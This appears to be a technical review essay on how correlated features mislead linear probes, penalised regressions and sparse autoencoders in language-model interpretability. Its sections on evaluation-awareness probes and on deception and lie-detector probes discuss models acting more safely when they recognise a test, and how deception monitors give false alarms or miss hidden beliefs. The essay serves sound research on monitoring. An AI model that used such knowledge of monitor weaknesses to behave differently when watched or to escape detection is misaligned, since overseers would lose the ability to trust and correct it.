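Low cosines are weak evidence for separate representations, because two perpendicular weight vectors can give identical readings if some neurons are collinear. Ying and colleagues weight the cosine by the covariance of the test activations. The weighted cosine predicted how well a probe transferred with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. But the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. When one probe classifies those data almost perfectly, this correlation is nearly a measure of the other's success. The close fit therefore follows largely from how the measure is defined, though the comparison does show how misleading ordinary cosines can be.

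### Searching for truth without labels

Human labels record what people think is true, which may differ from what a model has learned. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels with contrast-consistent search (CCS). They wrote each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and trained a linear probe to turn the two activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the answer is true. The probe minimises

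[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy these conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can make both loss terms zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, even whether the text ends with the word "Banana". If g is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, the probe outputs p⁺ = g and p⁻ = 1 − g. The proof does not guarantee that a linear probe can produce these outputs from real activations, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested this.

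One experiment tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) and two standard clustering methods on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, using film reviews with positive or negative sentiment as the correct answer. With ordinary prompts, all three methods recovered the sentiment accurately. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each prompt, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. The clustering methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead. Many CCS probes did the same with 100% accuracy, and whether a probe did so depended only on its random initialization.

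In a more realistic version, each prompt included a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods predicted Alice's opinion better than the sentiment of the review. But Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may instead detect whether the two sentiment words in the prompt are the same, which would give the same results as tracking Alice's opinion.

These failures came from the choice of variable, not from collinearity, since the distracting words were assigned at random. The CCS objective rewards consistency, and truth is only one of many consistent features. The argument that consistency would pick out truth failed, but sentiment remained readable, since a probe trained with labels worked well in all the experiments.

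Farquhar and colleagues doubt that truth-like features are few enough for researchers to list them all and choose the right one. Predicting internet text requires tracking what many people and groups believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

### Refusal and harmfulness

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction mediates a chat model's refusals. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes one version of their method, which subtracts the average last-token activation for 450 harmless prompts from the average for 450 harmful ones. A chat model normally refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones, so this contrast varies harmfulness and refusal together.

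Write H for "the request is harmful" and R for "the model refuses", each 0 or 1, and suppose the activation is

x = c + H·v_H + R·v_R + noise

If harmfulness (H) and refusal (R) always agree, the data again determine only the sum, v_H + v_R. Researchers nevertheless often used the refusal direction to measure harmfulness.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, supplied the missing combinations by collecting harmless requests that models refused and harmful requests that models accepted, along with refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. They measured activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes a few formatting tokens after the request. Activations for the two unusual groups were closer to those for requests of the same harmfulness at the end of the request, but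 closer to those for requests that received the same response at the end of the prompt.

The comparison shows which feature has the longer vector at each position. In the model above, accepted harmful requests average c + v_H. This average is |v_R| away from that of refused harmful requests and |v_H| away from that of accepted harmless ones, so it is closer to the refused harmful group whenever v_H is longer, even if v_R is also substantial. With all four groups, a regression on H and R at each position could estimate both vectors.

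Zhao and colleagues also tested the two directions by steering. They followed a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No". They interpret the latter result as an unchanged judgement about harm.

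The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does not merely produce refusals. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. In an online discussion of *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers confirmed that they counted "No" as the refusal response in this test, so steering towards refusal could favour "No" whether or not it changed the model's judgement of harmfulness. Swapping the answers, so that "Certainly" meant harmless, would separate the two explanations.

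Later results support the separation for some models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a cosine of only 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model. Steering along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of judgements in a Qwen model. In a Llama model, it initially reversed 23%, but none in a stricter test that matched the size of the added vector and compared it with random directions. Across four models, refusal appeared to depend on harmfulness in two and on broader moral content in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear.

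The original contrast is another case of no overlap. The claim that one direction mediates refusal still holds, because it concerns the vector's effect on responses, but the lack of overlap undermines the later assumption that the same vector measures harmfulness.

### Evaluation awareness

If a model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, safety tests will make it seem safer than it is. Researchers have therefore trained probes to detect evaluation awareness, usually by comparing activations on benchmark questions with those on ordinary requests. Benchmark questions also have a distinctive format, such as four lettered answers.

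Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the format separately. She rewrote ordinary user requests as benchmark questions and added an informal kind of evaluation prompt, taken from the opening turns of a dialogue dataset. She trained one probe on the usual two groups and another on all four. The figures are the percentages of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation, at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B:

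| Prompts | Trained on two groups | Trained on four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Informal evaluation prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe follows the format. Its training data contain only two of the four combinations, so again there is no overlap. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, which suggests the probe responds to the rigid template rather than the style of the language.

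Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the evaluation context. The evidence is weaker here, because each of the four groups came from its own source. A linear boundary can divide the centres of four groups in any way, as long as they don't lie in one plane. The probe may instead have learned to recognise dialogue openings and machine-rewritten requests. Testing it on new sources would help. One such test was discouraging, because the probe classified none of 920 prompts from two published safety benchmarks as evaluation, although some of these may resemble real users' requests.

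The wording around a task can confound a direction, as can the task's format. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) kept the task text identical and changed only the surrounding words that presented it as a test or as real use. He wrote six versions of each and crossed them, giving 36 pairs. Two directions from the same pair, fitted on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37.

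Noël estimated that all the wordings shared 27% of the variance in direction, and that most of the rest was specific to the evaluation or deployment wording. These figures imply that a direction from one pair has a cosine of about 0.52 with the shared component, and that averaging all 36 pairs would raise this to about 0.83. Adding more tasks with the same wording would barely increase the cosine. Even the shared component could reflect vocabulary common to all six evaluation wordings.

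Noël found that the choice of wording can reverse the relationship between a model's size and its evaluation-awareness score. Among four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size was 0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another. Two published studies had disagreed about the sign of this relationship, and both results fall within Noël's range. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so this share may differ for larger ones.

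Researchers also have to choose which variable a probe should detect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that a question resembles an exam from reasoning that the user may be testing the model. A student could paste an exam question into a chat while doing homework, and a safety tester could write something that looks like an ordinary request. A probe that accurately detects exam-like questions would misclassify both cases if it were used to detect testing.

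This evidence undermines model comparisons that rely on one format or one pair of wordings, but it doesn't show that language models lack a representation of being tested.

### Deception

A lie detector must do more than detect false statements, because a model can say something false without lying when it is mistaken, playing a character or translating someone else's lie. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained deception probes on models that they had instructed to be honest or deceptive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) recounts that they then tested the probes in situations where models deceived without being told to, such as simulated insider trading. Success in these tests is evidence that the probes detect more than the instructions to be honest or deceptive.

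Other tests have exposed confounds. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned AI, applied the probes to harmless sarcasm, games that require wrong answers, and requests to recite or translate a deceptive line. The probes often gave false alarms on these cases, which contain the words of a lie but no intent to deceive. A dataset lacks such cases when every deceptive example in it comes from an instruction to deceive.

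von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined eight published probes for truth, lies and deception. They built three datasets in which true answers go with a different value of a suspected confounder than usual:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer more probable than the true one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
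- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the true answer breaks this rule, as in "(13)" beside "[11]" for 7 + 6.

All eight probes failed at least one test. Likelihood is the clearest example of an omitted correlated feature. True statements are usually more probable than false ones, but improbable truths and probable falsehoods are easy to find, so a dataset can include both. Compliance is closer to a problem of overlap, because several earlier training sets used system prompts that told the model whether to be honest, and the prompt alone predicted the label.

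The tests only partly isolate their targets. In the likelihood dataset, a scoring rule in the prompt rewards false answers, so a probe that tracks compliance could fail there too. Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflict with an instruction, and it passed all three tests. Its pass on the compliance test is less surprising than the other two, because its training data directly broke the correlation between truth and compliance.

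A more basic disagreement concerns what the probes should detect. Von Klinski and colleagues asked models to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and counted the characters' false statements as lies because they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant. *Position* used similar characters, including a medieval peasant, but counted their false statements as honest because there was no intent to manipulate. A probe that flags such statements would pass the first evaluation and fail the second. Collecting more role-play data would not resolve this, because the two evaluations test for different variables.

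Deceptive intent is hard to separate from the wording of the prompt that induces it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in deception probes' performance, while the choice of training data explained 2.5%. The paper argues that the probes detect patterns of intent, which would explain why the prompt matters more than the facts under discussion, and that developers should train probes for specific kinds of deception. But probes that tracked the wording of the prompt would produce the same result. Using several differently worded prompts for each kind of intent would help distinguish the two explanations.

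*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a better contrast, comparing honest and deceptive answers to the same prompt, so the prompt's wording can't predict the label. It kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way in ten out of ten attempts, then added a hint towards another answer. It sampled each hinted prompt up to 16 times to collect one honest and one deceptive answer. Deception is still correlated with following the hint, because every deceptive answer follows it and no honest answer does. Adding hints towards the correct answer would provide cases in which a model follows the hint honestly.

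### When a confounded probe is still useful

Defenders of these probes can reply that a detector does not need a direction that represents only deception. If deception nearly always occurs with some other readable feature, a probe that tracks that feature will still detect most deception. Koopmans made the same point about prediction, which does not require identification as long as the system does not change.

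A probe that tracks only a feature correlated with its target can still be right about 95% of the time when the correlation is 0.9. If the correlation disappears in use, the probe does no better than chance on balanced labels, and this failure can't be predicted from its high accuracy on the original data.

The reply therefore works best for narrow tasks with familiar inputs. Devbunova's first probe could help find standard benchmark questions in a log of ordinary chats, where few users write in that format. But a developer could not use it to check whether a model recognises a realistic safety test, because it missed every informal evaluation prompt she tried. Ying and colleagues similarly suggest that general truth directions may be good enough for monitoring, even though specific ones work better for steering.

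The condition is stricter when the target is rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 responses are deceptive, and 2% of the honest ones involve role-play, recital or translation. A probe that wrongly flags half of that 2% produces about 1,000 false alarms from these alone, at least ten for every deceptive response it catches. This may be acceptable if each alarm only leads to a second check, but not if it leads to automatic punishment or retraining. Retraining also changes the system, so a correlation measured beforehand may no longer hold.

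Deception monitors may also be used on a different kind of lying from the one they were trained on. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models. When prompts induced the lies, all four detectors generally did better on more capable models. Cooney then tested them on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, after checking for those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. The activation probes and the detector based on output probabilities did much worse. Only the detector that read the reasoning remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, and Cooney attributes this partly to having chosen models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning.

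## Does regularisation separate correlated features?

Researchers usually fit probes with a penalty on the weights, because a layer often has more neurons than the probe has training examples. The penalty also makes an ambiguous regression return a single answer. This doesn't solve the problem of correlated features, because the form of the penalty determines which answer is returned and adds no information about which answer is true.

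In the earlier case, x₂ always equals x₁ and the true coefficients are 3 and 1, so the data determine only that the coefficients add up to 4. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. This sum is 16 for (4, 0), 10 for (3, 1) and 8 for (2, 2), so ridge gives equal coefficients. It would give the same ones if the true coefficients were (4, 0) or (104, −100). The lasso uses an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values. This sum is 4 for (4, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 2), so the penalty does not favour any of them.

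### Ridge: from the filter to the difference of means

A ridge probe minimises the average squared prediction error plus λ|w|². Its weight vector is

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Cov(h, b)

With λ = 0, this is the ordinary least-squares probe, the decoding direction. As λ grows, λI outweighs Σ and the vector approaches Cov(h, b)/λ, which is parallel to the difference of means. The penalty therefore determines where the probe's direction lies between these two.

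In the two-feature model, suppose that v_b and v_l are perpendicular with length 1, and code the labels as 1 and −1 so that each has variance 1. Let k be the noise variance in each coordinate plus λ. The weight on v_l, relative to the weight on v_b, is then

ρk/(1 + k − ρ²)

The noise variance and the penalty enter only through their sum, so a penalty of λ has the same effect as adding independent noise of variance λ to every neuron. The table shows the result for ρ = 0.9 and a noise variance of 0.01:

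| k | Weight on v_l relative to v_b | Accuracy for b overall | Accuracy for b where b and l differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (no penalty) | 0.045 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 99.9% | 97% |
| very large | 0.90 | 98.9% | 77% |

Overall accuracy hardly changes as the direction goes from nearly pure to almost evenly mixed, because b and l differ in only 5% of cases. Accuracy on held-out data from the same source therefore gives a researcher choosing λ little information about how mixed the direction is.

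Ridge has the opposite effect on noise that is independent of the feature. In the two-neuron example from Haufe and colleagues, where the pattern was (1, 0) and the best filter was proportional to (1, 2), a ridge penalty makes the filter proportional to (0.15 + λ, 0.30). At λ = 1, the second weight is 26% of the first, so the penalty has moved the probe towards the pattern. A heavy penalty can therefore remove distracting noise from a direction while adding a correlated feature to it. Rescaling the neurons also changes the result, so if a researcher standardises them first, a heavily penalised probe no longer approaches the difference of means of the original activations.

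### What ridge saves in variance

Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, proposed the method for regressions whose least-squares coefficients were too large or had implausible signs. They wanted coefficients that engineers could use to control a process, not just to predict its output. Users of a purely predictive equation could be warned not to take its partial derivatives, but Hoerl and Kennard called this "a useless caution in practice". Steering a network with a probe's weights misuses a predictive equation in a similar way.

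They split the expected squared distance between the ridge estimate and the true coefficients into variance and squared bias:

σ² Σ μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ)² + κ² Σ αᵢ²/(μᵢ + κ)²

Here κ is the penalty, σ² is the noise variance, the μᵢ are the eigenvalues of X′X, and αᵢ is the component of the true coefficient vector along the i-th eigenvector. Collinearity makes some μᵢ small, so the first sum is large when there is no penalty. As κ increases from zero, the first sum falls immediately, while the second sum starts at zero with zero slope. Hoerl and Kennard concluded that there is always a positive penalty that gives a smaller expected error than least squares.

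Ridge regression can greatly reduce the error in estimated feature directions. In the earlier encoding regression with 1,000 cases and ρ = 0.99, the least-squares estimate of v_b had a typical cosine of 0.58 with the true vector, and the difference of means had 0.70. The best ridge penalty raises the cosine to 0.77 and cuts the expected squared error of the two estimated vectors by about 80%. But the average ridge estimate of v_b still contains two thirds as much of v_l as of v_b.

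If the network does not represent l at all, least squares would give l a vector that averages zero over repeated samples, with a large standard error. Ridge with the same penalty would on average give l a vector along v_b, two thirds as long as the one it gives b. The ridge vector would also vary less from sample to sample, and a researcher could mistake this consistency for evidence that the network represents l.

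A ridge estimate is also the posterior mean of the coefficients under a normal prior centred on zero. In the example, the data clearly determine the sum of the two vectors, but the prior pulls the estimate of their difference towards zero, so on average it is only a fifth as long as the true difference.

The best penalty depends on the length of the true coefficient vector, which is unknown. Hoerl and Kennard suggested plotting the coefficients against the penalty (the ridge trace) and choosing a penalty at which the coefficients have settled and have sensible signs and sizes. We rarely know what signs to expect for the coordinates of a feature direction. The plot is still useful as a warning, because if the direction turns a long way as the penalty changes while accuracy stays flat, the penalty determines much of its angle.

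### Lasso and elastic net

The lasso handles correlated variables badly, although it seems suited to finding the few neurons or features that matter because it sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved that if two variables are identical, any split of their combined lasso coefficient is equally good, as long as both shares keep its sign. A strictly convex penalty such as ridge forces the two coefficients to be equal.

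When two variables are nearly identical, which one the lasso keeps depends on small chance differences in the sample. Suppose two standardised neurons have a correlation of 0.99 with each other, and correlations of 0.60 and 0.59 with the label. At all but the smallest penalties, the lasso gives the first neuron all the weight, since the second adds almost nothing to the prediction. With 200 examples, the gap of 0.01 is about as large as its sampling error, so the lasso could easily select the second neuron in another sample. The same can happen to features in an encoding regression. A researcher using the lasso might conclude that a network represents "A4 is empty" and not "A4 is legal", and then conclude the reverse from new games.

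The elastic net adds a ridge penalty, with strength λ₂, to the lasso penalty. This produces what Zou and Hastie call a grouping effect, in which highly correlated variables tend to enter or leave the model together. If two standardised variables have correlation ρ and coefficients of the same sign, the gap between the coefficients, relative to the size of the outcome, is at most

√(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂

This bound falls to zero as ρ approaches 1. In one simulation, 15 of 40 variables affected the outcome. These 15 formed three groups of five, with correlations of 0.99 within each group. The lasso typically kept 11 variables and the elastic net 16, and the elastic net's prediction error was about a quarter lower.

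However, the 15 variables in that simulation all had the same true coefficient, so the grouping rule happened to be correct. If only one member of each group had mattered, the elastic net would still have spread the weight across all five. The elastic net's advantage for interpreting a probe is that it lists the neurons that could replace one another, whereas the lasso would list one and omit the rest.

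In the limit of large λ₂, the elastic net ignores correlations between variables. After a correction for shrinkage, each coefficient depends only on that variable's own covariance with the outcome, and small coefficients become zero. For a probe, this amounts to a difference of means with its small coordinates removed. On a prostate cancer dataset, cross-validation selected a λ₂ of 1,000, which is effectively this limit, and the prediction error was 24% lower than the lasso's. The test set had only 30 patients, so this is weak evidence about accuracy in general, but it shows that tuning for prediction can select a method that does not separate correlated variables.

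### When the penalty falls on the control variables

Economists have a more specific worry about penalties. Often only one coefficient is of interest and the other variables are there as controls. Suppose that

y = θd + βx + noise

where d is the variable of interest, x is a control, both have variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. If a penalty on the control shrinks its coefficient from β to β̂, then in a large sample the estimate of θ becomes

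θ + ρ(β − β̂)

This is the omitted-variable formula, applied to the part of β that the penalty removed. If θ = 0, β = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a ridge penalty of 0.19 on the control halves its coefficient. The estimate of θ is then 0.45, although d has no effect.

The lasso can drop the control. Suppose β is 0.2 and the noise has variance 1. Once d is in the regression, adding the control x reduces the residual variance by only 0.0076, so a typical lasso penalty would exclude it. The estimate of θ is then too high by 0.18. With 1,000 cases, its standard error is about 0.03, so the bias is more than five standard errors.

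Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen proposed a remedy called double selection in 2014. The researcher first uses the lasso to find controls that predict y, then uses it again to find controls that predict d. The researcher then regresses y on d and every control selected in either step, with no penalty. In the example, x strongly predicts d, so the second lasso keeps it and the bias disappears. A control that both steps miss must be only weakly related to d and to y, which limits the bias from omitting it.

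The standard error in the example rises from about 0.03 to 0.07, because the final regression again has a VIF of 5.3. Double selection thus restores the uncertainty that the lasso had hidden. The method assumes that the researcher has measured the relevant controls and that a fairly small number of them capture most of the confounding. It cannot separate d from a control that always equals it.

For a direction such as "A4 is empty", a researcher could start with hundreds of labels for other squares and moves. One lasso would select the labels that predict the activation, a second would select the labels that predict whether A4 is empty, and the final regression would include both sets. The second lasso would probably select "A4 is legal", so the researcher would still have to decide whether to hold legality fixed.

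### Hallucination neurons

Studies on "hallucination neurons" illustrate what the lasso can and cannot establish inside a language model. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers can predict a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false answer.

They asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. For each neuron, they divided the length of its output vector by the length of the whole layer's output and averaged this ratio over the words of the answer. They fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to these values and selected the neurons with positive weights. On Gemma 3 4B, the classifier was right 76.9% of the time on trivia questions, compared with 62.0% for a classifier given the same number of random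 neurons.

Gao and colleagues describe the weights as "directly interpretable as the marginal contribution of each neuron" to the log-odds of hallucination. But when neurons are correlated, each regression weight depends on which other neurons the penalty has kept. The penalty's strength also determines how many neurons are selected, and Gao and colleagues chose it to maximise the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's own accuracy on trivia with the selected neurons suppressed. The second score favours neurons that the model can do without on this task, which partly determines the size of the set.

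Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model. Each has 34 layers of 10,240 feed-forward neurons, or 348,160 candidates. They used three question-answering datasets covering trivia (TriviaQA), biomedicine (BioASQ) and web searches (NQ-Open). They then checked the selected neurons for correlation with unselected ones, refitted the probe on five bootstrap samples, and compared the selection with the top-ranked neurons under an L2 (ridge) penalty. Bootstrap overlap is the number of neurons that two selections share, divided by the number that appear in either. The results for Gemma were:

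| Dataset | Neurons selected | AUROC | Correlation above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Bootstrap overlap | Also top-ranked under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 0.820 | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 1 of 10 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 8 of 8 | 0.69 | 2 of 8 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 4 of 4 | 0.45 | 0 of 4 |

A handful of neurons predicts wrong answers well on two of the three datasets and only modestly on the third. Cavus and colleagues say their margins on the first two exceed the original study's, but the figures are not comparable because theirs is the AUROC minus 0.5 and the original's is the gain in accuracy over random neurons. Detection also carries over between datasets, as a probe trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.868 on BioASQ.

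The evidence that these particular neurons are special is much weaker. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron outside the set. But two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half of their variance. Such a partner alone implies a VIF of about 2, and it might be a poor substitute. The highest correlation was 0.973, which implies a VIF of about 19. Deleting the selected neurons and refitting the probe would show more directly whether others can replace them.

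The bootstrap overlap of 0.47 means that two selections of ten neurons typically share about six. Chance would produce almost no overlap among 348,160 candidates, so the lasso's selection is fairly stable, though some of the neurons change with the sample. Only 0–25% of the neurons matched between the L1 and L2 rankings. We would expect this disagreement if the lasso picks single members of correlated groups, but it could also arise because an L2 penalty spreads small weights over a very large number of neurons, which makes its top ten rather arbitrary.

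The comparison between datasets gives better evidence that different neurons can carry much of the same signal. The neurons selected on NQ-Open and BioASQ did not overlap, yet a probe trained on NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. One neuron, number 4,146 in layer 16, was selected on both TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma and again on BioASQ in MedGemma. It is a reasonable candidate for further experiments, though it may also be a stable representative of a larger group of correlated neurons.

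Cavus and colleagues also set the selected neurons to zero and measured how often the model answered correctly. For comparison, they intervened on random neurons from the same layers:

| Model and dataset | No intervention | Selected neurons suppressed | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |

They conclude that suppressing the selected neurons has a significant effect beyond that of suppressing random ones. But their significance test compares suppression with no intervention, not with suppressing random neurons. On TriviaQA, suppressing random neurons accounted for 1.4 of the 2.4 points lost. On BioASQ, suppressing random neurons changed accuracy by more than suppressing the selected ones did, and in the opposite direction.

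It is also odd that suppressing these neurons lowered accuracy, since it should have raised accuracy if they caused false answers. This may be because Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, while the original study intervened only on those with positive weights. The larger set may therefore include neurons that are more active when the answer is correct.

A second study, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026), set the selected neurons to zero in three models, and the rate of wrong answers changed by 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. The wider group of correlated neurons could still have a causal role, because if several neurons carry the same information, the model can use the others when a few are set to zero. Cavus and colleagues propose comparing the selected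 neurons with their highly correlated partners, but have not yet done so.

These results also do not settle Gao and colleagues' causal claim, which was about compliance, not factual accuracy. They found that amplifying the neurons generally made models more willing to accept false premises, give up correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions.

Vaddi and Vaddi obtained an average overlap of 0.467 between selections made with different random seeds, close to the bootstrap figures above. Across six subjects, including law, finance and computer code, their probes had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. They infer that each subject has its own hallucination neurons. But some tasks were classifications, such as whether code is vulnerable, and any wrong answer counted as a hallucination. If most of the model's errors on such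 a task were of one kind, a probe could do well by detecting which answer the model gave. It would then do worse than chance on a task where most errors were of the opposite kind. In one model, a probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements, which fits this explanation as well as theirs.

### Making concept vectors orthogonal

Another kind of penalty acts on the angles between directions. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, applied one to image classifiers trained on photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes. "Beard" and "necktie" often occur together in these photographs, because both are mostly found on men, and their concept vectors point in similar directions. If the rows of a matrix C are the concept vectors, scaled to length one, the penalty is

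α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

This term is zero only when all the vectors are orthogonal. The researchers added it to the loss that produces the differences of means. With α between 0.0001 and 1, the vectors became fully orthogonal and their average AUROC rose slightly. With much larger values of α, the average AUROC fell sharply. Some individual concepts lost accuracy even when the average did not fall.

Erogullari and colleagues take the preserved AUROC as a sign that the vectors still point the right way. In the two-feature model, if v_b and v_l are perpendicular and equally long, the two differences of means tilt towards each other by the same amount, and turning both outwards until they are perpendicular recovers the directions of v_b and v_l exactly. If the true directions are 60 degrees apart, the same procedure still makes the estimates perpendicular, so each ends up 15 degrees from the true direction.

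Now suppose the network represents b and not l, with ρ = 0.9 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Both differences of means lie along v_b, apart from sampling error. Making them orthogonal by rotating each equally puts each one 45 degrees from v_b, in a plane that the sampling error determines. Projecting onto either vector still recovers b almost perfectly, so the AUROC stays at about 1.00 for b and 0.95 for l. A researcher would see two orthogonal concept vectors with unchanged accuracy, although the network represents only one of the concepts.

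Almost unchanged accuracy therefore mainly shows that many directions fit about equally well. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, a few dozen vectors can turn away from each other and still detect their features almost as well. If two features always occur together, the penalty does not give a unique answer. The data then determine only the sum s of their encoding directions, and s can be split into perpendicular vectors a and s − a in many ways, because a can end anywhere on the sphere that has s as its diameter.

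The paper's interventions are better evidence. When the researchers added the original "necktie" vector inside an image generator, the altered faces also gained moustaches and glasses. The orthogonalised vector added a necktie with fewer such changes, though the paper shows this only in a few example images.

In a controlled test, timestamps were added to 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier for blond hair would learn to rely on them. A white box was also added to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Removing the original timestamp vector from the activations helped only slightly on images with timestamps and considerably reduced accuracy on clean images. Removing the orthogonalised vector worked well on both.

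The penalty's assumption may be close to the truth for a timestamp and a box, which have little to do with each other visually. It is less safe for features that a network is likely to store along overlapping directions, as Nanda expected for "A4 is empty" and the unembedding vector for A4. Making those two orthogonal would remove the overlap that a researcher wants to measure. All four combinations of timestamp and box occur in the data, so a regression on both labels could have estimated the two directions without assuming the angle between them.

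A simple check is to measure the AUROC for neckties separately among people with beards and people without. A vector that only tracks beards would score about 0.5 in both groups, even if it scored well on the full set of photographs.

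## Do sparse autoencoders separate correlated features without labels?

Probes, differences of means and their penalised versions all need someone to label the features first. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels, because they estimate both the feature vectors and the features' values from the activations alone. An autoencoder computes the activity levels z of its units from an activation h, and then a reconstruction ĥ from z:

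z = ReLU(W(h − d₀) + c)

ĥ = d₀ + Dz

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so no unit can have negative activity. The vectors d₀ and c are biases. Each column of D is one unit's decoder vector, which researchers usually interpret as an encoding direction. With these vectors kept at length one, training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λΣzᵢ

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty on activity. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k most active units. The L0 is the average number of active units per input.

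### How sparsity chooses between descriptions

Reconstruction error alone can't determine the feature vectors. A decoder D with activities z gives the same reconstruction as a decoder DM with activities M⁻¹z, for any invertible matrix M. Requiring the activities to be sparse and non-negative rules out most of these alternatives. Suppose two features have perpendicular vectors v₁ and v₂, and all four combinations of the features occur. Units along v₁ and v₁ + v₂ can reconstruct every activation except v₂ alone, which would require a negative activity for the first unit. Inputs that contain only the second feature therefore distinguish the correct pair of vectors from this alternative.

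A sparse autoencoder with a spare unit could use it for a combination of two features, because one active unit is sparser than two. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) mentions the example of a "red triangle" unit alongside units for "red" and "triangle". Such a unit improves sparsity little when the features are rare and independent. If each occurs in 1% of inputs, they occur together in only 0.01%, and the spare unit would improve sparsity more if it represented something else. If their correlation is 0.9, they occur together in about 0.9% of inputs, so a unit for the combination improves sparsity far more.

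Othello has no positions in which A4 is a legal move but not empty, and those are the inputs needed to separate the two features. Let a and b be perpendicular vectors of length 1 for "A4 is empty" and "A4 is legal". An empty square that is not a legal move contributes a, and a legal one contributes a + b. With units for "empty" and "legal", both must be active whenever A4 is legal, for a total activity of 2. With units for "empty but not legal" and "legal", whose vectors point along a and a + b, only one must be active, with an activity of √2. Both pairs reconstruct the activation exactly, so the sparsity penalty selects the second. This is the same relabelling that the encoding regression could not rule out, and the penalty would select the second pair whichever one the network used.

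Chanin and colleagues give the example of a unit that seems to track cities in the United States but stays inactive for New York and Detroit, which have units of their own. Researchers call this pattern feature absorption.

### Too few units

A different error appears when an autoencoder has fewer units than there are features, which is almost certainly true of autoencoders trained on language models. Chanin and colleagues call it feature hedging. They trained an autoencoder with a single unit on activations built from two features, with perpendicular vectors of length 1 in 50 dimensions. Feature 1 was present in 25% of inputs, and they varied how often feature 2 accompanied it:

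| Relation | Feature 2 present, given feature 1 | Feature 2 present, without feature 1 | The unit's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Feature 1 only |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | Feature 1 plus about a quarter as much of feature 2 |
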